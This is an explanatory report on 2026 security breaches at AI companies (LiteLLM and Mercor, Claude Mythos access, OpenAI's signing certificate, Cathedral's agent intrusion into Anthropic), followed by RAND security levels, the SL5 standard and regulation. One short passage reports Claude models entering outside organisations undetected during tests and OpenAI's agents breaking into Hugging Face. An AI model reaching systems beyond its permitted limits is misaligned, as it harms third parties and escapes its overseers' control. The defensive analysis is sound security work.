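A breach in March 2026 passed through several companies. It began when attackers planted malicious code in Trivy, a program that scans software for known vulnerabilities. LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services, was one of the projects that ran the compromised Trivy.

In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's leaders, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), describe three weaknesses in the system that built and published their software. It downloaded the Trivy scanner without specifying an exact version. All its steps shared one environment, so the scanner could read secrets meant for the publishing step. Those secrets were long-lived credentials, so the attackers could steal them and use them later.

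On March 24 the attackers used them to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the packages searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, Kubernetes tokens and other secrets on any machine that ran them. They encrypted what they found and sent it to a web address that looked like one of LiteLLM's. PyPI blocked the packages after about 40 minutes.

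The package was available for 40 minutes, which was long enough to compromise Mercor, a company that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among its customers. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) says an intruder had access to some of its systems from March 24 to March 30 and downloaded personal data. The access presumably lasted about six days because the stolen credentials kept working after the package was removed.

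Accounts of the damage differ widely. SecurityWeek's *Mercor Hit by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* reports that the extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken 4 terabytes. Fortune mentions unconfirmed reports that the data included customers' datasets and details of their secret AI projects. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported in April that Meta had suspended its work with Mercor and that OpenAI and Anthropic had opened investigations.

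Mercor (2026) said in June, after its investigation, that the breach had affected sensitive information about only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. It said the effect on customers' information was also very limited, because many customers have the experts work on the customers' own platforms. It also said that all the leading AI labs had since increased their work with it. The true extent of the breach remains uncertain, because extortionists benefit from making it look large and Mercor benefits from making it look small.

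Other LiteLLM users were safe if they ran its official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the program and its components, because the image specifies an exact version of each component. Another simple precaution is to allow outgoing connections only to approved addresses. This would have stopped the malware from sending the secrets to the attacker's address, even at a company that had installed the bad package.

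Short-lived credentials would have helped at both companies. At LiteLLM, there would have been no permanent publishing credential for the scanner to steal. At Mercor, credentials that expired after an hour would have given the intruder much less time, unless the intruder used that hour to create another way in.

An egress limit would have helped less. Copying 4 terabytes in six days takes an average of about 62 megabits per second. A limit of 10 megabits per second would have cut the theft to about 650 gigabytes, still enough to include identity documents and descriptions of how a customer trains its models. Encryption at rest probably did nothing to stop an intruder with valid credentials.

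LiteLLM has since separated testing, scanning and publishing. It has also been moving to temporary publishing credentials, which PyPI issues after verifying the publishing job's identity, much as SPIRE does for a training job. It now signs its Docker images. Signing the Python packages could have exposed the two bad versions, which the attackers uploaded without going through LiteLLM's build system. Users would have had to check the signatures, though, and LiteLLM would have had to store the signing key apart from its other secrets.

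### Outsiders using Claude Mythos

In April 2026, outsiders gained unauthorized access to Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had restricted to selected users because of its hacking abilities. Tom's Hardware attributes their success partly to knowledge from the Mercor breach. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes a security expert who said it took only "a contractor, a URL pattern and a Day-One guess". The outsiders seem to have worked out the model's web address from a known pattern and used a contractor's access to get in.

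Under zero trust, knowing a model's address isn't enough to use it. The service would have checked whether each person was allowed to use that particular model, and refused a contractor's account that had only general access. Zero trust would have been much less effective against a contractor who had permission to use Mythos and shared the account. Encryption and TEEs would not have helped in either case, because the outsiders were querying the model in the normal way rather than copying its weights.

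Tom's Hardware also repeats an allegation that LiteLLM's breach resulted from fake security credentials supplied by a company called Delve. LiteLLM's explanation is more convincing because it shows step by step how the malicious scanner got the publishing credentials.

### OpenAI's signing certificate

A week after the LiteLLM attack, a malicious version of Axios, a software library for sending web requests, ran inside one of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that an automated job downloaded and ran it on March 31. The job helped sign OpenAI's Mac applications and had access to the certificate that shows they are genuine. An attacker with that certificate could have made malware look like ChatGPT.

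OpenAI concluded that the attacker probably did not get the certificate, partly because of when the malicious code ran and when the certificate reached the job. The company replaced it anyway and told Mac users to update their applications by May 8. It found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data or altered its software.

OpenAI blamed a configuration error. The job used a floating tag, a label that can later point to different code, instead of a hash that identifies exactly one version. It also had no minimum waiting period before accepting new packages. Using a hash or a waiting period would probably have kept the malicious version out, since people often discover such packages within hours or days.

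A separate signing service would have given further protection because, like a good KMS, it would never have released its key. Malicious code in the job could at most have requested signatures, and the service would have logged the requests.

### Cathedral and Anthropic

Four former staff members of the US Department of Government Efficiency founded the security start-up Cathedral in 2026. In October it disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours, as part of a programme that lets outside researchers test Anthropic's security. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through other companies' software for administration, sales, human resources and IT. Cathedral says the agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

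Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of systems, which held some business contacts and basic account records. It said the agents never reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights. Anthropic also said Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网, *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统*, 2026). Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

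The two companies disagree about what the test means. Cathedral sees a serious gap between new methods of attack and the defences around some of America's most sensitive technology. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the national security implications, broke some of the programme's rules and did not fully disclose what it had done. Cathedral replies that it kept its access to data to a minimum. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report for *The Washington Post*. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, but he considers the risk from connected applications common.

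The test is weak evidence that the weights were safe, although Anthropic's account of them is reassuring. Cathedral worked under rules and says it limited what it accessed, whereas a spy would have kept looking for a route from the business systems to the research systems. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, quotes an unnamed Trump administration official who feared that China might not be far behind. That worry is reasonable for salaries and Slack messages, but it doesn't follow that China could get the weights as easily.

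Neither company has named the software or the flaws, so it is hard to say which control would have kept Cathedral out. Narrower permissions would almost certainly have reduced what it found. For example, a sales tool may need customers' contact details, but it doesn't need to read researchers' messages. Encryption at rest would have made little difference if the tools already had permission to read the data.

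End-to-end encrypted chat could have protected discussions of new models, provided the business tools could not decrypt the messages. Staff would have lost some conveniences, such as using other software to search and summarise their messages. Anthropic might reasonably accept that loss for a few research teams but not for the whole company.

### A recorder in a conference room

The eighth case involved an alleged hidden recording device rather than a computer break-in. In October 2026, police arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding the device in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot.

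If the accusation is true, neither encryption nor zero trust would have stopped the recording, because a recorder in the room picks up speech that was never encrypted. The office network could have blocked an unknown device, but a recorder can store the sound or send it over a mobile network. OpenAI would have needed physical measures, such as searching the room for devices and limiting who could enter it alone. A recorder in that room might capture research findings or business plans valuable to a competitor.

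### How the intruders got in

Five of the eight cases involved a supplier, a contractor or outside software. At least three involved credentials that were stolen or gave too much access, and four involved misconfigured systems. These groups overlap, and the Mercor breach, for example, involved outside software, misconfigured builds and stolen credentials. Only the alleged recording at OpenAI falls outside all three groups.

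TEEs are designed to stop attackers from reading a running program's memory from outside, but nobody is known to have done that in any of the eight cases. The LiteLLM malware collected secrets from running programs, but it was part of software that its victims had installed, so a TEE would have protected the malware along with everything else inside it. Attestation could have helped if the company's KMS had refused keys to a program with an unapproved version of LiteLLM, but specifying the exact version to install would have blocked the malware with less work.

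Ordinary encryption of stored data would have stopped few of these breaches, because most of the intruders reached systems that decrypted data for them. It mattered more for a flaw in ChatGPT's Mac application. Fortune (2024) reports that in July 2024 an engineer found the application storing conversations in plain text on users' computers, where a hacker could easily read them. OpenAI fixed the flaw by encrypting the conversations.

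A company with a limited budget should therefore start with its suppliers, credentials and settings. TEEs become more valuable once those are secure, or when a company must run its model on machines it doesn't control. Few companies have run models that way for long, which is one reason there are no public cases of it going wrong.

### Thefts that never come to light

A careful theft of model weights may also go undetected, so the absence of a known theft is poor evidence that none took place. Copying a file doesn't remove the original, and a state that steals weights has no reason to demand a ransom or boast about it.

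Victims often fail to notice intruders who are far less careful. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude models had entered three outside organisations during tests, and that two of the organisations told Anthropic they had not detected it. The three hosting companies in Dragos's study had not noticed their thieves either. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents also showed that a developer's limits on its own models' network access protect other companies.

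Even a company that notices a breach may not disclose it publicly. Someone broke into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its technology. OpenAI told its employees in April 2023, but the public learned of the breach only in July 2024, when *The New York Times* reported it. Laws that require companies to announce a breach usually concern personal data, which is why Mercor had to notify its experts. A company that loses only a training method often has no legal duty to disclose the loss.

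The record is also skewed towards problems that outsiders can find. Wiz and Cathedral look for weaknesses they can reach over the internet, and an extortion group advertises what it has stolen to get paid. But nobody outside a data centre can search for a device attached to a server's memory.

These differences can make the public record misleading. Suppose criminals and states each carry out 20 thefts, and 16 of the criminals' thefts become public but only one of the states' does. Criminals would then account for 94% of the public cases but only half of the thefts. The eight cases are therefore a good guide to the mistakes that criminals and researchers exploit, but not to what a capable state would do.

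| Incident | What it exposed | How entry happened | What would have prevented or reduced it | What would have made little or no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2023 | 38 TB, including passwords and internal messages | Public link with an overly broad token | Prevented by a short-lived, read-only token for one folder | Encryption by the storage service |
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | Chats and secret keys | Database with no password | Prevented by a login or microsegmentation; chats also protected by a TEE that keeps no logs | Disk encryption |
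| Mixpanel, November 2025 | OpenAI customers' names and email addresses | Phishing of a supplier | Probably prevented by security keys; reduced by sending less data | Zero trust inside OpenAI |
| LiteLLM and Mercor, March 2026 | Credentials, experts' personal data and possibly customers' datasets | Malicious package | Prevented by exact versions or blocked outgoing connections; reduced by short-lived credentials and egress limits | Encryption at rest |
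| OpenAI and the Axios library, March 2026 | Possibly a signing certificate | Malicious package | Prevented by exact versions or a waiting period; reduced by a separate signing service | Encryption at rest |
| Claude Mythos, April 2026 | Use of a restricted model | Guessed address and a contractor's access | Prevented or reduced by checking each person's permission for the model | Encryption, TEEs and egress limits |
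| Cathedral and Anthropic, October 2026 | Business records and, according to Cathedral, Slack messages | Flaws in suppliers' software | Reduced by narrower permissions for connected tools | Encryption at rest |
| OpenAI conference room, October 2026 (alleged) | Possibly executives' conversations | Hidden recording device | Reduced by room searches and restricted entry | Encryption, TEEs and egress limits |

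## How well protected are the leading AI companies?

OpenAI and Anthropic can probably protect their model weights from most criminals, but not from a state determined to steal them. The *Financial Times* reported in December 2026 that security reviews had reached this conclusion, and Anthropic's statements largely support it. The reviews used RAND's scale, which compares a company's defences with what different attackers can do, so a rating doesn't depend on victims noticing or announcing a theft.

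### RAND's five levels

For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. The report lists 38 ways to steal weights. The researchers included methods they had found in real attacks, methods that most of the experts who commented considered new but likely, and a few that several experts said states had used in secret.

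The experts then estimated how feasible each method would be for five kinds of attacker. RAND defines these attackers by the people, time and money they can spend on one operation, and each security level should stop most attacks by the matching attacker:

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
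| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading states in their routine operations | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

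Between SL3 and SL5, the attacker's budget grows a thousandfold and the attacker has more methods available. A criminal gang mostly has to break in over the internet or bribe someone. A state can also intercept communications, plant an employee or tamper with hardware before delivery.

The scale is approximate. RAND's feasibility scores are rounded averages of expert opinion, most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods, and some disagreed strongly. RAND also chose these team sizes in 2024, when AI agents were much worse at hacking. Ten criminals with today's agents may be able to do work that used to take a much larger team, so a company that has not improved its defences since 2024 may have slipped down the scale.

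RAND observes that most people who work with a model don't need to read all its weights. For SL3, it recommends interfaces that make copying the weights difficult. For example, a researcher could run the model or measure the activity in one layer, but the interface would have no command for downloading them.

Such interfaces matter because a trusted person can leak a model without hacking anything. RAND counts at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Meta had given LLaMA to approved researchers, and someone posted it online. Mistral blamed an employee of one of its early customers.

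RAND advises companies to start using confidential computing soon, although it considers this harder than its other urgent recommendations. Confidential computing is part of the benchmark at SL4 and SL5, where the key to the weights has to stay inside the TEE. This is because a state might control an administrator, an employee of the cloud provider or, through a secret legal order, the provider itself. Any of them might be able to edit an ordinary KMS's policy so that it releases the key, but this won't work if the key never leaves the TEE.

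The attacker then has to defeat the TEE. A state could do this with physical attacks that chipmakers don't design against, so a company aiming for SL4 needs a well-guarded building as well as a TEE.

### At or just below level 3

On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026: *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). The newspaper also quoted Brianna Rosen, who has studied both companies' defences and once worked at the White House National Security Council. She said the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below what they would need against China.

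Anthropic disputed this description of the reviews, telling the newspaper that RAND had conducted them without access to the company's internal systems. This is a serious limitation, because an outsider can't see whether a company enforces its access rules or how quickly its staff respond to an alert. Reuters could not independently verify the report.

But Anthropic had already admitted much the same weakness. According to Faisal, Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. It described sophisticated insiders, and state attackers that combine previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no leading developer meets this standard.

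RAND's SL3 covers insiders as well as criminal gangs. Anthropic's safeguards do not cover sophisticated insiders, so a reviewer could reasonably place the company slightly below SL3 on that fact alone. The evidence about OpenAI is weaker because it consists mainly of two anonymous sources and Rosen's assessment.

One rating for a whole company can also hide differences between its models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) notes that the rating applies to the companies, not to particular models. A company might keep an unreleased model in a small, isolated cluster while running an older one on thousands of servers in several countries. The unreleased model could then be much harder to steal than the rating suggests.

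### What the companies have promised

The companies' published commitments don't cover all the threats they describe. When Anthropic introduced its stricter ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it aimed to stop most non-state attackers, but not states or sophisticated insiders. The August 2026 risk report shows that this gap remained, even though Anthropic's models were far more capable by then.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses RAND's scale directly. Its 2025 version recommended SL2 for models that could greatly help someone carry out cyberattacks, SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. DeepMind presented these as levels for the whole industry. Securing one company's model does much less good if a thief can steal a similar one from a competitor.

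OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) lists controls instead of a RAND security level. They include zero trust principles, encryption, network segmentation and tight limits on access. The list helps engineers decide what to build, but outsiders can't tell from it which attackers the company expects to stop.

OpenAI and Anthropic have been hiring from US intelligence agencies to defend against foreign spies, as Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. These recruits may know how states approach employees and suppliers, which few software engineers learn at work, but they can't bring classified information with them. Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that Rosen argues the government should share its threat assessments and expertise with the companies.

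On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. In six weeks, a company can remove unnecessary access, tighten network rules and fix known flaws before it has new weights to protect, but it can't build a shielded data centre or get a chipmaker to redesign a GPU. The delay does little to protect Anthropic's existing models, except by freeing staff to work on their security.

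Rosen told the *Financial Times* that better protection would require the companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict employees' access. Mehta points out that these measures could slow research. If only one company adopts them, it may fall behind its competitors, which helps explain why companies that openly describe the danger still haven't removed it.

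### What level 5 would require

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025, is working out what a company would have to build to stop the most capable states. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), published in March and updated on June 4, contains 43 controls in ten families. A control is one security requirement, such as having two people approve an operation. Most of the controls come from a NIST catalogue, and the standard adds instructions for AI companies.

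Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), who wrote the standard, want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to turn it on within six months of deciding to. They cover facilities, hardware and staff first because these take years to prepare. For example, a chipmaker needs years to add a security feature to a processor. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the work, although the acknowledgments say this doesn't mean they endorse all of it.

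The standard starts by putting the systems for developing, training and internally using the protected models on a separate network, with no connection to the internet or other outside networks. Within it, "Weight Enclaves" contain the weights and the few programs that must read them. An enclave runs only tested and signed code, and researchers can't write and run code interactively there. Experiments designed by an AI model run outside the enclave, in a confined environment.

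Each enclave has to fit in one building and have hardware that limits how quickly data can leave. To move anything too large for that limit, someone has to carry an encrypted disk. This is a serious problem for a company that trains one model across several data centres, because the data centres need to exchange updates constantly. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some kinds of training might exchange updates by disk once a day, but they call the idea speculative and say such training may prove infeasible.

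A model on this network also can't answer customers over the internet. The standard is mainly intended for a company close to automating its own AI research, when using a model internally might be worth more than selling access to it. Such a company could keep its best model for internal use and sell a weaker one. SL5 would cost far more for a company whose income depends on selling its best model.

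The protected network can connect several sites if two devices from different suppliers encrypt the traffic on each link in turn. If each device independently had a 5% chance of containing a flaw that the attacker could exploit, the chance that both did would be 0.25%. The chance would be higher if both suppliers used the same faulty component or software.

The standard also requires encryption up to the AI chip. Data arrive encrypted, only the chip can decrypt them, and the chip encrypts the results before they reach the host. The keys stay in a protected part of the chip. Current hardware doesn't fully meet these requirements. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs still depend on a TEE in the CPU, whereas the standard requires the chip to block the host by itself and resist physical tampering.

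Signed code can still leak weights if an attacker runs approved programs in an unexpected order. One program might copy weights into working memory, and another might send the contents of that memory to the host as results. Each is safe in its usual place, but together they export the weights. The chip could prevent this by accepting only approved sequences of programs. Alternatively, engineers could combine several steps into one larger program and verify that it never leaks data.

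The buildings resemble the rooms where US agencies handle classified information. Their walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, normally windowless, and visitors enter through a pair of interlocking doors that stops anyone from slipping in behind them. Shielding blocks the faint radio signals from computers, which a nearby spy could use to work out what the computers are processing. Staff may not bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones, and at least two people with the highest internal clearance must always be present.

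Cables from an enclave need hardened or alarmed conduit once they leave the protected area, even if their traffic is encrypted. US rules for classified rooms require such conduit only for unencrypted traffic. Using it for encrypted traffic too makes it harder for a spy to collect ciphertext to decrypt later.

Some remaining problems have no known solution. Nobody can reliably detect training data that a capable attacker has poisoned, so the standard requires companies to isolate and screen outside data while researchers look for better methods. Thiergart and colleagues also don't know whether a long-distance link can be secured against the most capable states, or whether a private employer can vet its staff well enough without government help. An employer's background check is unlikely to expose someone whom a foreign intelligence agency has trained and given a false history.

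The timetable may also be too slow. The standard cites OpenAI's expectation that it will have automated researchers by 2028, the earliest date the task force gives for SL5. The group predicts in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that companies on their present course will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, proposes a national programme to speed up work on hardware, software, staff and facilities.

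### Secrets small enough to remember

Even a company that reached SL5 for its weights could lose the knowledge it used to train them. A competitor who learned how to train an equally good model with 20% less computing power would benefit without seeing the weights.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) identifies 44 ways to steal these insights and proposes five levels of protection, matched to the same five kinds of attacker. Some insights fit in a few lines of code or can be read from a screen, so an egress limit does not protect them.

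RAND's main recommendation is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. Suppose a company has 12 important training methods and 300 researchers. If everyone knows all 12, a spy has to recruit only one researcher to learn everything. If a separate group of 25 knows each method, the spy has to recruit someone from all 12 groups. The disadvantage is that researchers often make progress by combining ideas, and two groups that can't talk to each other may spend months on the same problem.

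The two lowest levels mostly extend ordinary business security. The third adds formal classification of secrets, network segmentation and measures against insiders. Protection against capable states could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. These restrictions would be hard to combine with the open way many researchers prefer to work, and some might drive away the people whose knowledge the company wants to protect.

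RAND leaves each company to decide which insights are worth this effort. A small improvement that competitors will probably find within months may need little protection. A new method of breaking encryption could deserve the highest level of protection, because it might fit on a few pages and a state could use it immediately.

According to Georgakopoulos (2026), *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic*, the *Financial Times* report also raised concerns about research data. But its ratings are based on a 2024 scale that covers only weights. A company at SL3 for its weights could be much worse at protecting its research, which far more employees need to know and discuss.

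### What governments require

The clearest binding rule on protecting models is in the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for each model and its physical infrastructure. The duty normally applies to models trained with more than 10^25 calculations and took effect in August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer that breaches this duty up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

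The law doesn't define "adequate". A voluntary code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply, gives more detail. It recommends encrypting stored weights and using confidential computing while a model runs. Companies that follow it should also state which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. These are roughly the attackers that RAND's SL3 is meant to stop, so a company could probably satisfy the code without being able to stop a determined state.

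California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights and to follow what they publish. It took effect in January 2026 and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a company can comply with a weak plan as long as it describes the plan honestly and follows it.

More detailed government advice is voluntary. In May 2025, the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and their partners published *AI Data Security*, which covers the data used to train and run AI systems. It recommends recording where data came from, checking hashes, using digital signatures that resist quantum computers, encrypting data and adopting zero trust. These measures make it harder to steal or tamper with a dataset, but the guidance was not written to protect weights from a foreign state.

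The agencies had already published advice in April 2024 on deploying AI systems securely. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* cites that advice. The UK code is voluntary too. NIST is also adapting its catalogue of controls for several uses of AI, but organisations don't have to adopt the controls.

*A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), published by the law firm Wiley, describes NIST's newest proposal, an August 2026 draft that analyses threats to data centres built for AI, identifies gaps in their security and suggests basic measures. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* explains that without a standard for AI, companies either treat their clusters like ordinary data centres or invent their own controls, which outsiders find hard to assess or compare.

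The US government is also asking the companies for commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September. To carry it out, they have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

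The auditors could answer Anthropic's objection to the *Financial Times* report if they get the access to internal systems that RAND lacked. How much they can establish about theft will depend on whether the new standards cover protecting weights and specify which attackers a company has to stop. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the newspaper that the companies could do much more and "should frankly be required to".
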